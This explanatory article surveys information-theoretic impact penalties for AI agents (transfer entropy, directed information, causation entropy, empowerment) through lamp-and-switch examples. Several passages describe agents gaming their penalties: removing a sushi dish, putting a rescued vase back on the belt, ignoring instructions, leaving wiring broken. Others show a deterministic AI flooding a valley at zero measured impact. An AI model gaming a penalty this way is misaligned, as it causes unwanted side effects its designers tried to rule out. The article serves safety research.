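# Can Information Flow Measures Tell Harmful AI Impact from Benign Influence?

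## What is an impact penalty, and why would anyone measure impact in bits?

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The penalty is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not require. Designers need a way to measure how much the agent changes the world, and some researchers have turned to information theory, the mathematics of communication, which measures in bits how strongly two things are linked.

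*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example, a robot whose designer rewards it for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the shortest path. The reward depends only on the box and is the same whether or not the vase breaks, so the robot will probably go straight through it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to anticipate all such damage.

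Research on this problem has since shifted from imaginary rooms to language models that act through software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) treats work on tool-using language models as a continuation of the side-effects literature. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether a model will accept a stated loss to avoid killing an animal, and every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

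### The penalised reward

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most proposals. Slightly simplified, it is

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer specified for the task. The baseline $b_t$ is the state the world would be in under some default course of events, such as the agent doing nothing. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the nonnegative number $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of deviation.

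Two cases from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) help show what $\lambda$ does. One agent can break a vase to save time. Another must break eggs to make an omelette. Both breakages are irreversible, but only the first is unwanted. Suppose, for illustration, that walking around the vase reduces reward by 2 points, that the omelette earns 10, and that $d$ scores either breakage at 4 units. The first agent then does better to walk around the vase if $\lambda$ is above 0.5, and the second still does better to make the omelette if $\lambda$ is below 2.5. $\lambda$ also converts the units of $d$ into reward, so if $d$ is in bits, $\lambda$ is in points of reward per bit.

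Real tasks may not leave such a wide gap. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does its job, and Lindner and colleagues point out that a single step can take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, ran into the upper limit in small grid worlds. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, but it also ended the episode, and the agent received a penalty of exactly $\lambda$ for losing its ability to do anything else. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agent never reached the goal. They suggest loosely interpreting $\lambda$ as the designer's degree of doubt about whether the reward is right.

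The choice of baseline also causes problems. The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, but then the agent is penalized for every change, whoever made it. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy environment in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a hungry customer. Under a starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change. Comparing the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing solves this problem but creates another. If the task is to rescue a vase from the end of a belt, the vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so the agent can collect the reward for rescuing it and then lower its penalty by putting it back on the belt. Turner and colleagues therefore compare the world at each step with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. Even so, doing nothing is not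 always a safe default, since a car whose driver suddenly does nothing on a highway will probably crash.

The remaining term, $d$, can be defined in several ways. Krakovna and colleagues measure how many states of the world become harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Turner and colleagues measure how much the agent's ability to score well on a set of other reward functions changes. An information measure is a third option for $d$.

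### Bits, coins and switches

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) describes entropy as the average number of bits needed to encode an outcome. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

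$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. If somebody sets a light switch by tossing a fair coin and the lamp always obeys the switch, switch and lamp share 1 bit. If the wiring is bad and the lamp obeys nine times in ten, they share about 0.53 bits. The quantity is symmetric. The lamp reveals as much about the switch as the switch does about the lamp, so the number by itself gives no clue as to which of them drives the other.

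Conditional mutual information is the same reduction with a third variable already known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z)$$

Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom and one at the top, wired so that flipping either changes the lamp, and a coin flip sets each switch. An observer who sees only the bottom switch learns nothing about whether the lamp is on (0 bits). An observer who already knows the position of the top switch can tell from the bottom switch whether the lamp is on (1 bit). Conditioning on what an observer already knows can also reduce the information two things share. If a coin flip sets a single switch that controls both a hall lamp and a kitchen lamp, the lamps share 1 bit, but they share none for an observer who can see the switch.

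Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a forecast $Q$ fits when the true probabilities are $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If a coin is fair, someone who expects nine heads in ten flips is off by about 0.74 bits. The error is infinite if they are certain the coin has two heads, because tails will eventually come up.

An identity in *Simulating Noisy Channel Interaction* (2014) shows why someone might measure impact in bits. Conditional mutual information equals the average divergence between two forecasts of $Y$, one made knowing both $X$ and $Z$ and the other knowing only $Z$. If $X$ is the AI's action, $Y$ the next state of the world and $Z$ the history so far, then the number of bits is the average amount by which knowing the action shifts the forecast of what happens next. Lindner and colleagues suggested a similar impact measure, the divergence between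 the probabilities of future states given the agent's actions and given the baseline's. They proposed comparing probabilities because in a chaotic world, where a small disturbance changes the weather, two individual histories always end up far apart, but two probability distributions that average over outside disturbances may not. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had turned the suggestion into a working penalty.

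The last idea is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing its value. It is usually written $do(x)$, a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In the earlier example, where one switch controls both the hall and kitchen lamps, seeing the hall lamp lit gives one bit of information about the kitchen lamp, because that lamp must be lit too, so $P(\text{kitchen on}\mid \text{hall on}) = 1$. If someone instead lights the hall lamp from a battery, its being lit gives no information about the kitchen lamp, and $P(\text{kitchen on}\mid do(\text{hall on})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

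### The appeal

None of these formulas mentions a vase. They take probabilities as their only input, so in principle the same penalty could go into a cleaning robot or a program that trades shares, and no designer would have to write down what is worth protecting in either case. There is reason to want to avoid writing that down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count how many bits about the designer's preferences an objective has to carry. They prove that, under their conditions, a capable enough agent pursuing virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes will bring about a catastrophe, unless that number of bits is impractically large. An impact penalty is an attempt to get some safety without supplying all those bits. (It is not obvious that their theorem covers such a penalty. They assume an objective fixed independently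 of the particular environment, once the designer's preferences are given, and a comparison with inaction depends on how the environment works.)

People may also find it easier to agree about impact than about value. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) remark that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed, despite their different values, that invading Poland had a large impact.

Measuring impact in bits also has a technical advantage, because mutual information does not change when values are relabeled. For example, it stays the same whether a temperature is recorded in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Amodei and colleagues worried that any distance between states would depend on how the states are described. A spinning fan could be a constant feature of the room under one description and constantly changing under another. Mutual information only partly solves this problem, because somebody still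 has to decide which variables to include and how finely to record them.

Other ways of measuring impact also work without a list of side effects to avoid. Turner and colleagues generated extra reward functions at random, and five were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects. Information theory also offers one unit for every kind of variable and a set of measures already developed in other sciences.

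### The proposal to penalise influence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests building a penalty from such a measure, under the label "Penalize Influence". The concern is what an agent could do, rather than what it does. For example, one might prefer that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if the robot will never use the water there. The paper quantifies this potential using empowerment, the largest mutual information that an agent could create between its future actions and the future state of the world. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more if it had the key.

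Researchers had mostly used empowerment as a reward. Agents that maximise it avoid walls and pick up keys without anyone telling them to. The 2016 proposal instead subtracted empowerment, as a penalty.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not present the empowerment penalty as workable in its original form. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings more than how much it affects them. A button that cuts power to a million homes can therefore count for only one bit, while a bystander writing down the agent's actions counts for the maximum. The penalty could also reward destruction, since a broken vase is one less thing for the agent to influence. The paper still considers the idea useful because it shows that a very simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence, and it leaves better variants to future research.

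*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments, each with a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. In the side-effects environment, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step, but a box stands in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, from which nothing can retrieve it, and the hidden score deducts 10 points for that. In a paragraph on possible remedies, Leike and colleagues repeat the objections to minimising empowerment and propose minimising only its irreversible or "destructive" component. As an example, they suggest measuring how many bits the agent's actions share with the change in information, or "value", between the world's present state and a later one. They did not test this proposal. The two learning algorithms they ran had no built-in defence against side effects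 and did badly on the hidden score.

Later work on impact penalties focused mostly on reachability and attainable goals. Turner and colleagues dismissed the empowerment penalty in one sentence, saying that its value depends too much on how one encodes the agent's actions. Some researchers have since returned to empowerment for a different purpose, protecting people's influence. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) notes that the reachability and attainable-utility measures track what becomes impossible for the agent, when the concern should be what becomes impossible for humans.

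### What a useful penalty has to do

To work like the fine for the vase, a penalty in bits must, among other things, increase with the effects the AI causes. The agent in the sushi restaurant would have been penalized for a meal that somebody else ate, so it took the dish away. A penalty computed from observed correlations could similarly penalize an AI for something it didn't cause, like attributing the light in the kitchen to the hall lamp.

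The penalty must also rise more for harm than for harmless influence. One argument is that any decent measure of size will do this on average. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad more often than good, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. But an average over random changes is a weak guide to an agent that chooses its changes. Bits are also portable because they ignore what the outcomes mean, which is a weakness here. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider an interface rewired so that every goal a person pursues through it produces the wrong outcome. The mutual information between the person's goals and what happens is unchanged, even though their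 chance of getting what they want has fallen to zero.

Lindner and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve information theory. An AI runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions, each with different waste. Its penalty is the mass of waste the plant releases. Some of the possible waste is oxygen and some is poison, and the reaction with the least waste by mass may release mostly poison. Raising $\lambda$ far enough shuts the plant down. At any lower setting, the AI can still pick the poisonous reaction, because a kilogram of oxygen adds as much to the penalty as a kilogram of poison.

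## What do transfer entropy, directed information and causation entropy measure?

Transfer entropy, directed information and causation entropy all measure how much knowing an AI's actions improves a forecast of the world. They differ mainly in what the forecaster already knows. All three are attempts to improve on mutual information, which is too crude to serve as an impact penalty by itself. Mutual information is the same in both directions and takes no account of time, so an AI that runs a power station might have as much mutual information with it as an AI that only reads its dials.

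The badly wired lamp can illustrate each of them. An AI controls the switch and chooses a setting at every clock tick by tossing a fair coin. One tick later, the lamp shows that setting nine times in ten and the opposite setting otherwise. Nothing else affects the lamp, and for now the AI does not look at it. Let $A_t$ be the AI's action at tick $t$ and $W_t$ the state of the world, which here is just the state of the lamp.

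### Transfer entropy

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy in 2000 for scientists who record two fluctuating signals and want to know which drives the other. Written for an AI and the world, it is

$$T_{A\to W} = I\big(W_{t+1};A_t^{(l)}\mid W_t^{(k)}\big) = H\big(W_{t+1}\mid W_t^{(k)}\big) - H\big(W_{t+1}\mid W_t^{(k)},A_t^{(l)}\big)$$

where $W_t^{(k)}$ stands for the world's last $k$ states and $A_t^{(l)}$ for the AI's last $l$ actions. In words, it is the uncertainty about the world's next state for someone who knows the world's past, minus the uncertainty for someone who also knows what the AI has been doing.

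The lamp's past is no help in forecasting the lamp, because the AI tosses a new coin every time. Someone who has seen only the lamp therefore faces 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who has also seen the switch still has to allow for the 10% error, which leaves

$$h(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

The transfer entropy from the AI to the lamp is the difference, 0.531 bits per tick. It is zero in the other direction, because nothing about the lamp helps predict a coin toss.

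Mutual information with a one-tick delay would also give 0.531 bits in the switch example, but Schreiber's transfer entropy conditions on the target's own past. The two measures differ for an AI that controls nothing and only displays whether a lamp is on. Suppose the lamp keeps its state from one tick to the next nine times in ten. The display then predicts the lamp's next state as well as the switch did, so the delayed mutual information is again 0.531 bits. But anyone who has seen the lamp learns nothing from the display, so the transfer entropy is zero. Without the conditioning, an impact penalty would be as large for an AI that only monitors the lamp as for one that controls it.

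Schreiber compared transfer entropy with delayed mutual information on a simulated row of chaotic units, each influencing only the next. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a regular alternation. Neighbouring units then had 1 bit of delayed mutual information but zero transfer entropy, because no new information was passing between them. At all coupling strengths, transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero. In recordings of a sleeping patient's heart rate and breathing, delayed mutual information was nearly the same in both directions, while transfer entropy was larger from heart to breath over a wide range of scales. Schreiber cautioned that both signals might be responding to some outside trigger.

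*Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) compares the part that the conditioning removes to a standing wave. A process can influence its own future through its neighbours, and an analyst could mistake this for the neighbours' contribution. But the conditioning only reaches back $k$ steps. Suppose a lamp endlessly repeats a random two-tick pattern and a display shows the lamp's previous state. The transfer entropy from display to lamp is one bit with $k=1$ and zero with $k=2$. Lizier and colleagues would ideally let $k$ go to infinity, but this is not generally feasible.

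They also split transfer entropy, which is an average, into the contributions of single moments. When the lamp follows the switch, that moment contributes $\log_2(0.9/0.5) = 0.85$ bits. When it doesn't, the contribution is $\log_2(0.1/0.5) = -2.32$ bits, because the switch misled the forecaster. If an AI were penalized by each moment's contribution, its penalty would be negative whenever the lamp didn't follow the switch, although over many ticks the penalty would still average 0.531 bits per tick.

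### The link to Granger causality

Economists had been using a close relative of transfer entropy for decades. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (Amblard and Michel, 2012) traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed in 1956 that one signal causes another if the first signal's past improves prediction of the second. One of his examples was morning temperatures in Albany and Boston. Weather in that region tends to move east, so Albany's temperature should help predict Boston's more than the reverse. Albany's temperature can do this without warming or cooling Boston. The econometrician Clive Granger turned Wiener's proposal into a statistical test, now called Granger causality. The usual version fits one linear forecast of a series from its own past and another that also uses the other series' past, then compares their errors.

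For Gaussian processes, in which all the variables jointly follow a bell curve, this comparison and transfer entropy are equivalent. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, so subtracting one entropy from the other leaves

$$T_{A\to W} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{own past}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{own past and AI}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the mean squared error of the best forecast. If an AI controls a heater, and knowing its past actions cuts the squared error in forecasting the room's temperature from 4 to 1, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. The standard Granger index is the logarithm of the same ratio without the factor of one half.

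This makes transfer entropy easy to compute when the Gaussian assumption holds. When the assumption fails, a linear test can miss influence entirely. Suppose an AI turns a dial left or right of centre at random, and the room warms according to how far the dial is from centre, in either direction. Including the dial's position doesn't improve a linear forecast of the room's temperature, but the transfer entropy from the dial to the temperature is positive.

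### Directed information

Transfer entropy is a rate, so many bits per step. Directed information is a total for a whole run of $n$ steps:

$$I(A^n\to W^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A^i;W_i\mid W^{i-1})$$

Here $A^i$ is the AI's first $i$ actions, $W_i$ is the world's response to action $i$, and $W^{i-1}$ is everything the world did before that. The information theorist James Massey gave this definition in 1990 while studying communication channels in which the sender can see what the receiver got. According to *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026), Massey built on 1960s work by Hans Marko, who wanted to describe conversation mathematically and applied his theory to two monkeys, labelling one of their patterns of interaction "dictator".

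For the lamp, each term of the sum is 0.531 bits, so the total over ten steps is 5.31 bits. The flow from the lamp back to the AI is zero when we count only what the lamp showed before each action.

Tsur and colleagues describe a gambling result that makes these numbers more concrete. Suppose two people bet on the lamp at even odds. One sees only the lamp's past and has no way to make money. The other also sees the switch before each bet and, by staking the right fraction each time, can in the long run multiply their money by about $2^{0.531} = 1.44$ per bet, which compounds to about fortyfold over ten bets. The directed information is the difference between the two growth rates.

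The relation to transfer entropy depends on how one numbers the steps. Each term of Massey's sum splits into two parts:

$$I(A^i;W_i\mid W^{i-1}) = \underbrace{I(A^{i-1};W_i\mid W^{i-1})}_{\text{transfer entropy}} + \underbrace{I(A_i;W_i\mid A^{i-1},W^{i-1})}_{\text{same-step information}}$$

If the log records the lamp's response one tick after the action, all 0.531 bits are transfer entropy. If it records both at the same tick, all 0.531 bits are same-step information and the transfer entropy is zero. This could easily happen by accident. For example, if the lamp takes a second to respond, someone who records the switch and the lamp once a minute will find no transfer entropy between them.

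*Transfer Entropy and Directed Information in Gaussian diffusion processes* (2016) leaves the same-step part out of the sum, on the grounds that information shared at a single instant has no direction. That is sensible for two brain signals, where nobody knows which changed first. The case for keeping the same-step part is much stronger with an AI, because the designer often knows that the software sends the action and then receives the response.

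So far the AI has been tossing coins without looking, which few useful systems do. Now let it watch the lamp. After a first coin toss, it sets the switch to whatever the lamp last showed, slipping one time in ten, and the lamp follows the switch nine times in ten as before. Over ten steps, the complete record of the switch and the complete record of the lamp share 4.33 bits. Some of that is the AI's effect on the lamp and some is the lamp's effect on the AI. Massey's "conservation law" separates them:

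$$I(A^n;W^n) = I(A^n\to W^n) + I(W^{n-1}\to A^n)$$

In this case 2.43 bits flow from the AI to the lamp and 1.90 flow back. A penalty on mutual information would have penalized the AI for all 4.33 bits, including the 1.90 that come from its attention to the lamp. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025), which applies Massey's results to language models, restates the general rule that directed information equals mutual information only when there is no feedback. There is always feedback when a chatbot reads each reply before writing its next message.

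In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) call the backward flow the agent's plasticity, meaning how far its observations shape what it does. Massey's formula for directed information requires both records to start at the beginning and have the same length. Abel and colleagues extend it to arbitrary stretches of time, so one could measure, for example, how much an AI's actions on Monday affected the world on Thursday.

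In the feedback example, the flow from the AI to the lamp fell from 5.31 bits to 2.43, although the lamp follows the switch just as reliably as before. The flow fell because the AI has become more predictable. A forecaster who has watched the lamp can now usually guess the next setting, so seeing the switch adds less. Directed information measures how much an AI's actions add to the forecast, which can differ greatly from how strongly the world responds to them.

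### Causation entropy

Suppose a relay is added between the switch and the lamp. The relay copies the switch and the lamp copies the relay, each with a 10% error rate, so the lamp differs from the switch 18% of the time. The transfer entropy from switch to lamp, looking back two ticks, is now $1 - h(0.18) = 0.32$ bits. It is positive even though the switch affects the lamp only through the relay.

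For someone trying to draw the wiring diagram, this is a false lead. Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, proposed a measure that also conditions on the past of third processes. For a chain $X\to Z\to Y$, in which $X$ reaches $Y$ only through $Z$, it is

$$C_{X\to Y\mid(Y,Z)} = H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t,Z_t) - H(Y_{t+1}\mid Y_t,Z_t,X_t)$$

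or the same with longer histories. Someone who knows the state of the relay gains nothing from also knowing the switch, so the causation entropy from switch to lamp is zero. Sun and Bollt tested this on a simulated chain of three chaotic oscillators. Transfer entropy from one end to the other was clearly positive and causation entropy was close to zero. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016), in *Information Flows?*, who are otherwise critical of both measures, agree that causation entropy can tell direct from indirect influence in such a chain.

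Sun and Bollt also found that transfer entropy can be positive from one process to another even when there is no direct or indirect route between them. They strengthened the coupling until one oscillator's next state depended almost entirely on a neighbour and hardly at all on its own past. Conditioning on its own past then removed very little, so transfer entropy was positive from an unconnected process that carried information about the neighbour. To avoid this, they choose the conditioning set step by step, starting with the process that predicts the target best, then adding whichever process contributes most beyond those already chosen, and stopping when the next contribution is negligible.

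Causation entropy is an improvement for mapping which processes directly influence which, but an impact penalty should also count indirect influence. If an AI emails a broker who then sells shares, the AI has affected the market, yet conditioning on the broker's actions reduces its score to zero. A designer would want to condition on processes that drive both the AI and the world, but not on those the AI acts through. The formula is the same for both, so telling them apart requires knowing beforehand what affects what.

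### Empowerment

Everything so far measures influence that an AI actually exerts. Empowerment, the quantity that Amodei and colleagues considered penalising, measures influence it could exert. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, defined it in 2005 as

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_n)$$

where $S_n$ is what the agent's sensors register after $n$ actions and the maximum runs over every way of choosing those actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. Mutual information depends on how a sender uses a channel, whereas capacity depends only on the channel.

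The coin-tossing AI uses the switch as informatively as possible, so its realised flow and its empowerment are both 0.531 bits per step. An AI that chooses "on" nine times in ten has the same empowerment but sends only 0.21 bits per step, because people can mostly guess what it will do. An AI that always chooses "on" sends none. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) use the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

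The original definition of empowerment needs changing before it can serve as a penalty, because Klyubin and colleagues deliberately count only effects that the agent can perceive. In their example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the neuron does not count towards the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result. Under that rule, an AI with its camera turned away from the lamp would have no empowerment over it. Later versions let the researcher choose what to include. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that matter. A safety designer would have to select the parts of the world worth protecting from disturbance, whether or not the AI can see them.

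The original formula also assumes that the agent commits to all $n$ actions in advance, as *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) points out, and it looks only at the end state. Since the lamp keeps no trace of earlier settings, ten actions would still count for just 0.531 bits. A version from 2011 by Capdepuy replaces mutual information with directed information, so that the agent can react as it goes and every response counts:

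$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\text{policies}} I(A^n\to W^n)$$

This gives 5.31 bits for ten steps. Empowerment is the maximum directed information over all the policies an AI could follow, including the one it actually follows, so realised directed information can never exceed it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this fact in their analysis of human power. They also give an upper bound on empowerment, which is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of available actions. For ten flips of a switch the bound is 10 bits, which the AI could reach only if the lamp never misfired.

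### Similar names for other things

Some similar-sounding terms are objectives for choosing behaviour. The principle of maximum causal entropy, for example, is to choose the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that meets some set of requirements and whose actions are otherwise as random as possible given what the agent has seen so far. The coin-tossing AI has a causal entropy of 10 bits over ten steps, and it would still have 10 bits if someone cut the wire to the lamp, because causal entropy describes how the AI chooses and doesn't measure its effect.

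Causal entropic forces, introduced by Wissner-Gross and Freer in 2013, push a system towards states that keep many futures open. Salge and colleagues think they may be a simpler forerunner of empowerment. They are also a rule for behaviour. "Causal entropy" without the "maximum" can also mean the uncertainty that remains about an outcome after an intervention sets its cause. In that sense, it belongs with causal information gain and interventional information flow.

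### The lamp with a penalty

The penalised reward for ten steps at the switch, using directed information, is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{10} R_i - \lambda\, I(A^{10}\to W^{10}) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} R_i - 5.31\,\lambda$$

where $R_i$ is what the AI earns from its task at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the price of a bit.

Directed information has an implicit baseline, although this formula doesn't show it. Each of its terms is the average divergence between a forecast that uses the AI's actions and one that doesn't. The second forecast still reflects the AI's habits, so the baseline is what the AI usually does rather than a world in which it does nothing. An AI that keeps the lamp permanently on therefore scores zero, as does an AI that never touches the switch.

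Suppose a person tosses a coin at each step, calls out "on" or "off", and gives the AI 1 point if the lamp matches. To anyone watching the lamp, the AI's actions still look like fair coin flips. Following the instructions earns 9 points on average, minus a penalty of $5.31\lambda$. Leaving the switch in one position earns 5 points on average, since the lamp is right half the time by luck, and incurs no penalty. The AI therefore scores higher by ignoring the instructions once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.75 points per bit.

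If we penalize empowerment instead of directed information, the penalty is $5.31\lambda$ whether or not the AI follows orders, so it keeps following them however large $\lambda$ is. The penalty matters only when the AI can change what it is able to do. If it could repair the wiring before starting, for example, doing so would raise its earnings from 9 points to 10 and its empowerment from 5.31 bits to 10. The AI would leave the wiring broken if $\lambda$ were above about 0.21 points per bit.

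## Do these measures track what the AI causes?

Information flow measures only partly track what an AI causes. Transfer entropy, directed information and causation entropy are all computed from a record of events, and they can be zero even when the AI fully controls its surroundings. They are always zero for an AI that responds to the same observations in the same way every time. Several researchers have proposed measures based on interventions, which fix many of these failures but are still zero for an AI that does the same thing every time. To detect that AI's effect, a designer has to compare the world with one in which the AI did nothing.

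### Two causes, one bit

James and colleagues built two examples from the exclusive-or, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. One example works like a lamp with a push button that switches it on if it was off and off if it was on. The lamp starts in a random state, and at each tick the AI tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button. The transfer entropy from the AI to the lamp is 1 bit per tick, because someone who knows the lamp's current state and then learns whether the AI pressed can predict the lamp's next state exactly.

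But neither the presses alone nor the lamp's past alone gives any information about whether the lamp is on. If an analyst starts with the presses and then adds the lamp's past, the lamp's past contributes the whole bit. The two sources provide the bit together, and transfer entropy assigns it to the AI only because the formula adds the AI last. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overstates the flow. This seems a minor fault for an impact penalty, since each press does determine whether the lamp changes.

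Their other example is more worrying. It works like a staircase lamp with two switches, where the AI and a person each toss a coin to set one switch. The transfer entropy from the AI to the lamp is zero, because knowing the AI's switch doesn't help predict the lamp unless you also know the person's. Yet every flip of the AI's switch changes the lamp. Causation entropy, which also conditions on the person's switch, gives the AI 1 bit. But it gives the person 1 bit too, for a total of 2 bits, when the lamp has only 1 bit of uncertainty. A designer who penalized a team of AIs by their causation entropies would therefore penalize them for more influence than they had.

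James and colleagues trace both results to a misreading of conditioning. Conditioning on a second source removes what both sources reveal separately but adds what they reveal only in combination, so it does not subtract the second source's contribution. They suggest counting only the "unique" information that one source alone provides, but in 2016 there was no accepted way to measure it. Directed information is essentially a sum of transfer entropies, so it has the same faults.

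### The copying loop

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, describe two processes that each copy the other's last state at every tick. A fair coin decides which one starts at 0 and which at 1, and both then alternate between the two states. Each process completely determines what the other does next, but the transfer entropy between them is zero in both directions because each process can already be predicted perfectly from its own past.

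Ay and Polani then describe a second pair of processes, which never interact. Each reverses its own state at every tick. This pair produces the same record as the copying pair, so any measure that uses only the record must give both pairs the same score.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, call the example "somewhat unfair" for this reason, and add copying errors so that the record does reveal which process affects which. If each copy goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the transfer entropy from one process to the other is

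$$h\big(2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big) - h(\varepsilon)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. The information that passes along the copying link is $1-h(\varepsilon)$. With an error rate of 10%, the transfer entropy is 0.21 bits and the link carries 0.53. With an error rate of 1%, the transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits although the link now carries 0.92. The more reliably one process controls the other, the closer the transfer entropy gets to zero.

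The AI that set its switch to match what the lamp last showed, with an error one time in ten, was in a noisy copying loop of this kind. Each step after the first added 0.21 bits to its directed information. Those steps would have added less if the AI and the wiring had both made fewer errors.

### An AI that follows a fixed rule

The copying loop is a special case of a more general result. A policy is deterministic if the AI's history fixes its next action, so that

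$$A_i = f_i(W^{i-1}, A^{i-1})$$

where $W^{i-1}$ is everything the world has done so far and $A^{i-1}$ is everything the AI has done. The rule $f_i$ can be anything at all. The first action has no history to depend on, so it is a constant. The second depends on the world's first state and on that constant, so it is a function of the world's first state alone. Continuing in this way, the AI's whole sequence of actions $A^i$ is a function of $W^{i-1}$. Someone who knows the world's past and the rule can work out every action, so no uncertainty about the actions remains:

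$$H(A^i\mid W^{i-1}) = 0$$

Each term of the directed information is therefore

$$I(A^i;W_i\mid W^{i-1}) = H(A^i\mid W^{i-1}) - H(A^i\mid W^{i}) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

and the total is zero however the world responds. The same argument makes transfer entropy zero, provided the stretch of history it conditions on is long enough to cover everything that the AI's recent actions depended on. Janzing and colleagues made the central point for a single link. If a cause is a copy of something the analyst conditions on, its conditional mutual information with the effect is zero, no matter how strong the effect.

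An AI that opens a dam's gates whenever an upstream gauge passes a certain mark may flood the valley every spring. But if the record includes the gauge, the directed information from the AI to the world is zero. Massey's conservation law then implies that all the mutual information between the AI and the world flows from the world to the AI.

The result also depends on what the record leaves out. In the earlier example of a person calling out "on" or "off", the AI's directed information over ten steps was 5.31 bits because the record covered only the lamp. If the record also includes each call before the AI acts on it, the directed information falls to zero, even though the AI behaves exactly as before.

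Many AI systems choose partly at random, as chatbots usually do when they pick their words. This helps less than one might hope. Rearranging the conservation law gives

$$I(A^n\to W^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(A_i\mid A^{i-1},W^{i-1}) - H(A^n\mid W^n)$$

The sum on the right is the randomness in the AI's choices, and the last term cannot be negative, so directed information can never exceed that randomness. An AI that picks the same one of two actions 99 times in 100 can score at most 0.08 bits per step. If an AI is certain to delete a database but words its log message at random, all of its directed information comes from the wording.

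### Setting the action from outside

If records cannot reveal what an AI causes, experiments might. Ay and Polani compare the idea to pouring dye into a river. The dye is useful because it does not normally occur there, so any that turns up downstream must have come from the person who poured it. Similarly, an experimenter can set the AI's action at random, ignoring everything that usually influences it, and see what the world does. Their measure of information flow is

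$$I(A\to W) = \sum_a p(a)\sum_w p(w\mid do(a))\,\log_2\frac{p(w\mid do(a))}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(w\mid do(a'))}$$

Information flow is the mutual information between action and outcome in an experiment that uses each action as often as the AI does, but at random times. The flow from one process to the other is 1 bit in the copying loop, and zero between the two processes that never interact. Ay and Polani prove that a positive flow always means there is a causal path from the action to the outcome.

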